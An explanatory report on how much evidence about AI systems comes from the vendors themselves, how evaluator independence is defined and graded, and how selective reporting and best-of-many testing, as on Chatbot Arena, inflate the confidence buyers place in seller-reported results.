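# Evidence from AI vendors and the independence of those who check it

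## What is assurance evidence, and what makes an evaluator independent?

AI assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence in claims about AI systems, for example that a system is accurate enough for a task or that it will refuse to help with a crime. Developers, their customers, specialist firms, universities and governments all do some of this work. A persistent problem is that the company selling a system usually knows the most about it and also gains the most from a good result.

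In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital is choosing software to summarise patients' records. The seller reports that, in its own tests, the system wrote an acceptable summary for 96 of every 100 records. The hospital has to decide what that figure shows. It may describe an earlier version of the product. The seller may have picked easy records, graded the summaries generously, or left out four other tests it ran. The figure could also be sound, since the seller has full access to the system and may have tested it more carefully than any outsider could. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), buyers in general are in this position, and typically rely on a mix of the company's own assessments and outside ones. The company's assessments draw on inside knowledge but carry a conflict of interest, while outside assessors often lack the access needed to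 judge the risks.

### Claims and the evidence for them

A claim is a statement about a system that could be false. "96% of summaries are acceptable" is a claim, and "this product is safe to use on our wards" is a much broader one. Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true. The seller's report is evidence for the first claim, but the hospital needs to establish the second, which requires premises of its own: that its records resemble the test records, that clinicians will notice the four bad summaries in a hundred, and that the seller won't swap the underlying model next month. Engineers sometimes write out such premises in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

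Audits can also provide different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but at the top level they could rule out deliberate deception about anything material. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

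The hospital's figure is a benchmark score, which means someone ran the system on a fixed set of test items and counted the successes. This scoring is often automated. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes automated evaluations as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement, and notes that a large language model often does the scoring. A red-team report records what happened when people attacked a system to make it fail. Such a report can establish that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there is none. A system card (the older name is "model card") is the document a frontier developer publishes with a new release to describe its properties and risks. System cards often cite outside findings next to the company's own.

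A score on any test means little without the conditions under which it was obtained. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment of a frontier model increasingly needs to disclose: which system the evaluators tested, what tools and surrounding software it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources were available, and how they checked the results. OpenAI is itself a seller, but its list would give the hospital good questions to ask about the report it has received.

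Incident records come from use rather than tests. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. They use "flaw" more broadly, for conditions that allow a violation whether or not anyone has yet come to harm. They compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Some accepted only security vulnerabilities, while others accepted any incident. Their forms had between 4 and about 20 required fields. Recipients did not pass reports on to other groups by default. So if the hospital finds nothing about its product in a public database, that is weak reassurance, because the developer may have reports that the database doesn't.

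### First, second and third parties

According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), who carries out an assessment matters as much to the public as how they do it. An assessment is usually called first-party when the developer examines its own product. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's or a contractual interest, and a third-party assessment from someone independent of both sides. The seller's report to the hospital is first-party. A trial the hospital ran on its own records before signing would be second-party in the sense common in product standards, where the second party is the customer. An assessment by a university laboratory with no ties to either would be third-party.

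A testing firm hired by the seller is a second party under the usage in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which uses the term "second-party contractors" and keeps "third-party" for evaluators with no commercial or contractual entanglement with developers. Illinois's law on frontier AI, SB 315, instead counts an auditor under contract to the developer as a third party. It requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

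Developers' own usage is closer to that of Illinois. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms arrange third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents them as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Both conventions are defensible, but a reader who sees "third-party tested" on a product can't tell who paid for the testing. "An outside firm that the developer hired" is longer but clearer.

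First-party work has merits, and the label alone is no reason to dismiss a result. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, took comments from companies and researchers on this question. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) judged internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones at that time, partly because internal evaluators have access to the relevant material. It added that pressure to publish internal reviews may make them less thorough. But it also said companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and concluded that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough.

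### What the checkers check

Checking software has two parts, verification and validation. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) defines verification as showing that the software corresponds to its specification, and validation as showing that it meets its operational goals. IEEE, the engineering association that maintains the main standard on the subject (IEEE 1012), likewise distinguishes conforming to requirements from meeting the intended use and user needs. The hospital's software might meet a specification to list every current medicine and still fail validation, because the night staff need a list of the medicines that changed that day. The Council observed that, in practice, engineers combine the two as "V&V". When an organisation separate from the developer does both, the work is called independent verification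 and validation, or IV&V.

Writers on AI policy often use "verification" in another sense. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean confirming that any specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. The two senses can give different results, because a seller's statement about its product may be accurate even though the product does not meet its specification. NTIA's list of questions for an audit includes whether the system is fit for purpose where people will use it, which is validation, and whether its performance and controls are as claimed, which is verification in the policy writers' sense.

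Under the same definitions, an evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The seller's 96% came from an evaluation. An audit is more demanding. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit can include evaluations, but it also needs criteria to audit against, and for AI these are often missing. The UK government reported in 2025 that technical standards for AI systems, and for the firms that assure them, were still developing. NTIA expected that without agreed standards an audit might become a judgement across many factors. Auditors would then have to disclose their scope and method for anyone to understand or compare the results.

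Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Accreditation is a check by another body (in Britain, UKAS) that certifiers, laboratories and inspectors work competently, impartially and consistently. The difference matters because a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer is competent. The UK government found that people could already earn certificates of competence in AI assurance, but that none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. "Conformity assessment" covers every procedure that shows whether something meets requirements, including the supplier's own declaration.

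### Independence as several properties

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independent evaluation as evaluation in which the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their infrastructure. This describes the goal well, but checking whether an evaluator meets it requires looking at several arrangements separately. Software engineers have had a scheme for this for decades. An annex to the 2004 edition of the IEEE standard (IEEE, 2005) divides independence into technical, managerial and financial, and grades each as rigorous, conditional or minimal. NASA uses the same division, but with "cost" in place of "financial". The Council's review of the Shuttle software gives the fullest account.

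Technical independence requires evaluators who took no part in building the system and who form their own understanding of the problem, independently of the developers. This matters because a builder who has made a wrong assumption tends to rely on the same assumption when testing. The Council extended the requirement to tools. Evaluators should use their own, and where a second simulator or compiler would be impractical, they should run extra tests on the shared one so that its faults don't hide faults in the product. In the hospital's case, if the seller's grading program passes any summary that mentions every diagnosis, a testing firm that borrows the program will reproduce the 96% and learn very little.

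Managerial independence requires responsibility for the check to lie outside both the organisation that develops the system and the one that manages the project. The evaluators choose which parts to examine, which techniques to use, what schedule to follow and which problems to pursue. They report to the developers and the project's managers at the same time, and IEEE specifies that they must not need the developers' approval first.

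Financial independence requires someone outside the development effort to control the evaluators' budget, so that nobody can divert the money when the project runs late. Evaluators can be paid and still be independent, provided the people they evaluate cannot cut off their funds. In the strictest form of IV&V, for example, the customer typically pays a contractor to do the evaluation.

An evaluator can have one of these properties and lack another. When the Council reviewed the Shuttle program, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was checking the program's software. The office reported directly to the centre's director, and the program's managers could not give it orders. The Council counted it as managerially independent of the program. But it was not financially independent, because the Shuttle Program Office paid for part of this work.

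Access is an added difficulty with AI, because a company that keeps its model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) on its own computers can decide who examines the model, in what form and for how long. Brundage and colleagues distinguish three types of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs. With gray-box access, they also see some of the internals, such as the model's written reasoning. With white-box access, they see everything, including the weights and training data. Most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most have also had no view of the developer's live internal systems, apart from a few recent trials with embedded evaluators, who work inside the company.

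Secure access matters as well as deep access, because an evaluator has a reason to go easy on a developer that can withdraw its access. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as controlling its resources only if no provider can take them away at its own discretion during the funded period. A philanthropic grant meets that test, while free credits from a provider meet it only partly. They also draw on AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluations. Its conditions include access that at least allows open-ended queries, enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests, enough time, and control over scope, methods and the presentation of results. Developers do have reasons to limit what they share, which according to the UK government include commercial confidentiality and the fear that sharing too much would put a system's security at risk.

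Freedom to publish is another separate property. The IEEE annex protects the evaluator's right to report to the project's managers, which may be enough when those managers act for the customer who will use the software. But millions of people and organisations rely on a general-purpose AI model, and they learn of a bad result only if somebody publishes it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default, so that others can judge the work and, where feasible, repeat it. Contracts often restrict disclosure, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. When Scale AI, a company that tests models, announced an agreement with the US government's AI Safety Institute,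 it described its testing as independent and added that developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute. Some limits on publication are reasonable, since a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a redacted version while boards and some regulators see the full one.

Access and freedom to publish can vary separately, just as the older three do. A university team with its own grant may choose its own questions and answer to nobody at the developer, yet do all its work through an ordinary customer account that the developer can close. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies' terms of service often prohibit this kind of safety research, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for it to be legally protected. A contractor inside the company may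 have far more access but need permission to disclose anything they see.

Governments and industries have combined these elements into three main regimes. Under independent verification and validation, an organisation separate from the developer checks the system against both its specification and its users' needs, usually during development. Under third-party certification, an outside body examines a product, system or organisation against stated requirements and formally declares that it meets them. Under self-attestation, the supplier makes that declaration itself, with no outside check beforehand.

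## How much of the evidence about AI systems comes from the companies that sell them?

The choice between these regimes would matter less if outsiders already produced most of the evidence about AI systems. Several research groups have counted who produces it, or how much of it companies disclose, and the results vary greatly by subject. Outsiders have published far more than developers on whether well-known models write biased or offensive text. The little evidence on who labelled a model's training data, and under what conditions, comes from developers. For most leading AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement), the sellers have published no safety results and there is no public record of anyone else testing them.

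### Who covers which subject

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest count. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can build products on) and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders wrote 211 of the later sources, developers wrote 17, and the other 20 were by developers who had tested both their own models and competitors'. The release reports included technical papers, model cards, blog posts and press releases. For outside work, the team searched for peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, which rank models by test score.

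Annotators checked each report for seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic if it didn't mention it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. The rules were slightly different for environmental impact and financial cost. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

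That gap is real, but it combines how often developers report on a topic with how well they do so. A release report scores zero for every topic it leaves out, whereas an outside paper is in the data only because it evaluated at least one of the topics. Across 186 release reports and seven topics, developers reported nothing for 873 of the 1,302 possible entries (67%). The averages that Reuel and colleagues give for companies, universities, non-profits and governments imply an overall average of about 0.56 for release reports, or about 1.7 if the empty entries are removed. The main problem with developers' reports is therefore that they omit topics. When they do address one, they typically give a result without much of the method, and their scores are still well below the outside average. That outside average is also somewhat higher because the search kept only peer-reviewed papers.

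The table shows how much of the evidence on each topic comes from developers. Each entry is one model's result on one topic in one source, so a leaderboard covering thirty models can add thirty entries. The developers' column leaves out release reports that give no result on the topic.

| Topic | Release reports that were silent (of 186) | Entries from developers | Entries from outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
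| Bias and stereotypes | 125 (67%) | 94 | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 93 (50%) | 189 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 121 (65%) | 103 | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 109 (59%) | 105 | 154 |
| Privacy | 154 (83%) | 54 | 162 |
| Financial cost | 100 (54%) | 89 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 171 (92%) | 15 | 0 |

Outsiders do best where they can learn what they need by using the model. For example, anyone with an account can send a model thousands of prompts and count the offensive replies. Using a model doesn't reveal how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, or for what pay, so the outside column for labour is empty. Outsiders can estimate costs, but a reliable figure needs underlying data such as the amount of computing power used. The number of entries can mislead here, because the outside entries on the financial cost of Alibaba's, Anthropic's and Google's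 models all averaged 1 out of 3 for detail.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information either. One person Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that some computing providers won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes environmental impact hard to work out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lets a company that lacks a figure still earn the point if it admits this and names the supplier it depends on.

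Undisclosed training data is a more serious gap, because it affects how to read every benchmark score. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Measuring the overlap directly requires access to the training data, which most developers keep private. Wan and colleagues assessed 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions. Even an outside team that runs a benchmark carefully may therefore be unable to tell whether a high score reflects memory or ability.

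Developers sometimes choose not to report results. Their reporting on environmental cost fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, although several had evidently known how to do it. Meta gave strong evidence on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vague mentions for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues held ten interviews with people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One company interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies leave it out to avoid looking bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but they fit the pattern in the scores, since the topics that developers neglect are mostly ones where a bad result would embarrass them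 and a good one wouldn't help sales. Another reason is a lack of methods, which is probably more important for privacy, where both interviewees and researchers had few reliable tests.

For all of these figures, the annotators scored how much a source reported, not how good the evaluation was. The team also left out tests that developers ran with the UK's AI Security Institute or with the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, because those tests deal with other subjects, such as biosecurity. The count therefore doesn't measure who produces the evidence on catastrophic risks.

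### Products with little evidence from anyone

When outsiders haven't tested an AI agent, there are usually no results from the seller either. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that the public could use, that could act with limited oversight, and that either attracted wide interest or came from a large or otherwise significant developer. For each agent they filled in 45 fields from public documents, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Companies commented substantively on only 4 of the 30.

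Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about third-party testing, so at least 18 had neither. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three agents: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The remaining four belong neither with these three nor with the 23 that had no information, and some products are hard to classify. HubSpot, for instance, reports that a security firm carried out a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) on its Breeze agents, but gives no method or results.

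Sellers were more willing to publish favorable results about their agents' abilities. Of the 30, nine reported scores on capability benchmarks, often without any safety results. Many of the business products had information security certificates, which suggest that the company protects its customers' data but give little indication of whether the agent will, say, follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

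"None found" in the index means that the team found nothing public, so a company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. The annotators also counted only evidence about the agent itself. Almost all of the agents run on a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish safety evaluations. Those evaluations are a partial substitute, because the seller adds tools, memory, instructions and permissions, and an agent's riskier behaviour can come from combining these with the model. Only four of the products had a system card written for the agent rather than the underlying model.

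The sample probably also overstates how much the market as a whole reports about safety. It is skewed towards prominent companies, and the biggest AI developers in the index reported the most about safety. A buyer choosing among smaller firms' agents will probably find less safety information.

### Whether outsiders can repeat the developer's tests

A seller's result is stronger evidence if someone else can repeat the test to check it. It is therefore useful to count how many results can be repeated, even though the count does not show who produced them.

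The transparency index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, and five of these directly concern outside checks on the company's evidence. Three cover whether the company has released the code and prompts an outsider would need to reproduce its evaluations of capabilities, risks and safeguards. The other two cover whether it names the outside parties that tested the model before release and those it hired to evaluate risks. Wan and colleagues found that companies ran many kinds of evaluations on their flagship models, but often disclosed little about their methods and gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce the results. Only some companies let third parties assess a model before release.

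The overall average was about 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. The 2024 average was 58. Some companies did withdraw information they had previously published, but the 17-point fall shouldn't be read as a trend because the two averages measure different things. Only nine of the 2025 indicators carried over unchanged, 55 were new, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter.

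The index also depends on the companies it grades. Seven of the 13 prepared their own transparency reports, while the research team searched for public information on the other six. All 13 could then respond to their draft scores, and the resulting clarifications and corrections raised the average by almost 10 points. This is a sensible way to avoid missing things, and it got new information published. But a company earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not anyone has checked that the disclosure is true.

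Promises about the future are weaker still. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies undertook to publish frameworks, which are policies describing how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria. Each score runs from 0%, for no mention at all, through 25% for a partial and underdeveloped treatment and 50% for a moderate one, up to 100%. One criterion asks whether third parties will replicate the company's evaluations of what its models can do:

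| Score for replication by third parties | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | Anthropic |
| 25% | OpenAI, Amazon |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |
| 0% | Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |

Even at Anthropic and OpenAI, outside involvement was at the company's discretion. Scores were no better for replicating tests of safeguards, with ten of the twelve companies at 10% or below. All twelve scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

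An external audit is no substitute for replication, as the case of G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, illustrates. It scored 90% for outside audit, having promised an annual external check that it complies with its framework, and 0% for replication. An auditor could confirm that G42 ran every test its policy requires without anyone repeating a single one. (All six authors did this work at SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework. They disclose this, and publish the reasoning behind every score.)

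These scores describe what companies have written down, and practice can differ in either direction. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company could also invite outside testers without having promised to. The documents also change. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have external teams test its safeguards, and Anthropic has replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues scored. Even so, the two companies whose frameworks scored highest overall, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also the only two in the agent index whose agents had documented third-party tests.

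### Who the outsiders are

Outside evidence covers some models better than others. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties mostly evaluate American models, followed by Chinese ones, and they think popularity is the main reason. A model made for a smaller market may have no outside evidence, leaving its developer's report, however thin, as the only source.

Evaluators are also unevenly distributed. Adan and colleagues looked at twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. Most had lead institutions in Kenya, Uganda, South Africa or Rwanda, or belonged to pan-African networks, but teams in Singapore and the UK, the United States or Spain led four. For each project, the researchers asked who decided what to test and how, and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it depended on.

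In some projects, African participants supplied data, translations or expertise to a test that others designed and ran. In others, they designed the evaluation but relied on someone else's resources to carry it out, and none of these projects achieved more than partial independence. A few teams had a real say in both the design and the running of the evaluation but lacked the resources to expand or continue. Extra computing credits would help all of them to some extent, but wouldn't let a team decide which questions to ask, whether to publish the answer, or whether to repeat the test on next year's model.

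Scarcity in Africa explains only part of this, because governments' own joint tests divide the work in a similar way. Adan and colleagues reviewed the three published exercises by an international network of public AI safety institutes and recorded what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led the 2025 exercise on AI agents. Kenya, the network's only African member, built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated material in Kiswahili. Its staff are credited as co-authors, but there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models, so it's unclear whether it could repeat the evaluation by itself.

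The twelve projects were chosen because they were visible and well documented, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the world's evaluators work under these conditions. They do show that the number of organisations named on an evaluation is a poor guide to how many of them could have carried it out alone.

### Why no single percentage answers the question

The share depends on what is counted, and the data of Reuel and colleagues support at least three answers. Developers alone wrote 203 of the 434 documents, or 47%. They account for 36% of entries, each of which covers one model and one topic. That falls to about 19% when release reports with no information on the topic are excluded. The 47% is closest to what a buyer finds when looking for documents about a model, while the 19% is a better guide to who has produced actual findings. Even the 19% is a poor measure of who has done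 the most work, because a single large leaderboard can add dozens of entries.

Of the 30 agents, which are products rather than models, 10% had documented third-party testing. Neither this figure nor the earlier ones apply to the hospital's record summariser, because Reuel and colleagues excluded models adapted for one use and Staufer and colleagues excluded products confined to one field.

It is also hard to say which evidence comes from outside. An independent estimate of a model's carbon emissions may start from the developer's own figure for computing power, so any error in that figure carries over into the estimate. Evaluators paid by the developer are also hard to classify. The transparency index gives companies credit for naming the evaluators they have hired, whom others would call second parties. Counting only studies whose authors took neither money nor data from the developer would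 produce a smaller outside share, but none of these counts applies that rule.

Finally, every count leaves out unpublished tests, and there may be many. A company employee interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that sensitive content "gets very intensive evaluation, especially at places like OpenAI and Anthropic". Yet those two companies' release reports averaged only 1.29 and 1.33 out of 3 on that topic. If the employee is right, the companies know much more than they report, and developers produce a larger share of all the evidence than of the published evidence.

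## How much weight does a test deserve if the seller chose to report it?

A seller can mislead buyers with true results by running several tests and publishing only the ones that went well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. Every number in that trial may be correct, but its readers will be more confident than they should be. With a few assumptions, we can calculate how overconfident they will be.

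### One pass out of how many?

Suppose a buyer thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Safe systems pass a test 95% of the time, and unsafe ones pass it 20% of the time. An outsider who has promised to publish the result either way runs the test once, and the system passes. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems, 95 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones would pass on average. Since 95 of those 115 systems are safe, the buyer's probability of safety should rise from 50% to about 83%.

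If the seller instead runs five tests of the same quality and reports any pass, an unsafe system fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it has a 67% chance of passing at least once. A safe system almost always passes at least once. Of the same 200 systems, about 100 safe ones and 67 unsafe ones now have a pass to report, so a system with a reported pass has only a 60% chance of being safe, even though the seller's announcement could be worded exactly like the outsider's.

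| Tests the seller may run | Chance that an unsafe system passes at least once | Probability of safety after one reported pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 83% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that passing one makes passing another no more likely, either among safe systems or among unsafe ones. Real tests of one system usually overlap. If all five always agreed, the seller would have no choice of results to report, and the figure for a reported pass would be 83%. Partial overlap gives a figure between 60% and 83%.

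Selective reporting also hurts sellers who don't do it. A buyer who thinks it equally likely that the seller ran one test or picked from five should settle on about 69%. An honest seller with a single test therefore gets less credit than the result deserves.

### Picking the best of several versions

Selection also inflates scores. A model that would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly will typically score about 2 percentage points (the standard error) above or below 80% on a test of 400. If a company tests ten equally good versions of the model and these errors are independent, the best will score about 3 points too high on average. With 27 versions, the excess is about 4 points. The excess will be smaller if every version answers the same 400 questions, because they then share some of the luck.

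If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores also vary by about 2 points, the best of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average version, and roughly half of that lead will be real. Testing the winner again would give an estimate of the real part.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The team found that companies could test several unreleased versions at once and then choose which to make public. It counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 with the leaderboard for vision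 models included. The paper's conference version reports that one company tried 27 versions before making public a model that ranked second.

To test how much a second try could help, the team submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the effect of many private tests, but the paper gives inconsistent estimates: about 100 points for ten versions in one summary, and about 50 points for twenty in the main text. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses that some of them had submitted models.

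LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. It attributed the gap between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that a policy public since March 2024 let any developer test as many versions as capacity allowed.

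LMArena is right that the size of the simulated boost depends on the spread chosen. Its point about noise is weaker, because a company that picks its highest score benefits from noise. The copies' scores had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5, which would require more votes per version. So the two sides differ less than they seem to, and the size of the boost depends largely on how many votes each version collects before the company chooses. Either boost could move a model up a few places, given that four models fitted into a gap of 17 points.

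Arena's rules now deal with part of the problem. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers try several versions and receive the results privately, but it marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes correct for luck because a version that was lucky with early voters isn't especially likely to be lucky with later ones. If the old votes stay in the average, an equal number of new ones halves the error. But the policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many versions a company tried. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time.

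More votes also can't help if the company tested one model and released another. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted on Willison's blog, 2025).

### Why buyers can't simply assume the worst

According to a well-known economic argument, sellers can't gain by hiding bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are in it, and any statement about the number must be true. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples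 therefore does best to state the true number, and a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not falsify them. He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those shown.

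The same reasoning would protect the buyer in the earlier example. A seller with more than one pass would have every reason to report them all, so a buyer who knew that the seller had run five tests would take one reported pass to mean four failures, and would put the chance of safety below one in ten thousand.

But this only works if the buyer knows there were five tests. Milgrom noted that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping this assumption by having a model where the buyer can't check how much data there is, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information. In one of them, managers can do so because investors are unsure whether they have any.

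Sellers can hide bad results when buyers can't tell who has tested. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers think that half of all sellers have tested their product. Out of 100 sellers, the 50 who haven't tested have nothing to report, and their products would score 50 on average. Buyers would badly undervalue these products if they treated silence as a zero, so they give silent sellers' products a middling value. Any tested seller whose score is below that value does better to keep quiet. The value settles at about 41, where about 21 tested sellers hide among the 50 untested ones and the whole silent group averages 41. If buyers think that 90% of sellers have tested, the value falls to about 24. At 100% it falls to zero, which is Grossman's result.

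In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye reaches a similar conclusion, that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information. This is a good theoretical reason for a public register of tests. Even if the register listed only which tests a company had run, and not the results, withholding a result would look bad.

Buyers of AI are mostly in the situation Dye described. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little information on whether the companies had run benchmarks they did not report. Most sellers of AI agents publish no safety results, so a buyer can't tell whether the tests went badly or never took place.

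### Making a seller's own test worth more

**Registering the test in advance.** An evaluator preregisters a test by publishing the question, the method and the criteria for success before running it. If the seller registers one test and reports the result whatever it is, a pass is again worth 83%, even though the seller ran the test. *PREP-Eval* is a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and register the plan, and may depart from it if they record and justify the change. For red-team tests, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that evaluators register the types of harm, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria.

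Developers can fix the terms of a test themselves before they run it. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) fixed its test data, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal test of its system for generating personalised content. It also limited how many times the system could be modified and kept the failed attempts on record. But such cases seem to be rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public records on 635 benchmarks, and the field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for all of them. Some plans may exist without a link, but *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues didn't require preregistration. In medicine, by contrast, most countries require clinical trials to be registered.

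A seller could also run the test privately, see a pass, and only then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a solution for outside researchers, who register their prompts, scoring rules and a rule for choosing the model before the model is released, so they can't have seen the results. This doesn't rule out early testing by the model's developer, which has the model before anyone else. A developer's registration is therefore more convincing if the test questions come from someone else and stay secret until the test, though the developer can still run the test itself.

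A complete record of every run is far more informative than one reported pass. In the five-test example, five passes out of five would put the probability of safety above 99.9%, and four out of five would still give 97%. Three out of five would give only 30%, which is lower than before any testing, although the seller could truthfully advertise any of those three passes. It is hard to prove that a record is complete. Someone who hosts the tests, as Arena does, can publish the number of attempts without judging the results, but no outsider has that count when the company runs tests on its own computers.

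A seller can make a reported pass easier to check by releasing what others need to repeat the test. A lucky pass is unlikely to recur. Suppose the buyer is 60% confident in the seller's claim after seeing the selected pass, and somebody then runs one new test of the same quality and publishes the result whether it is a pass or a failure. Another pass raises the buyer's confidence to about 88%, and a failure lowers it to about 9%. Replication can also expose generous grading. But *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of about 50,000 published results lacked at least one basic detail needed to run the test again. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders gave about 17% of the basic details on average, and developers gave none.

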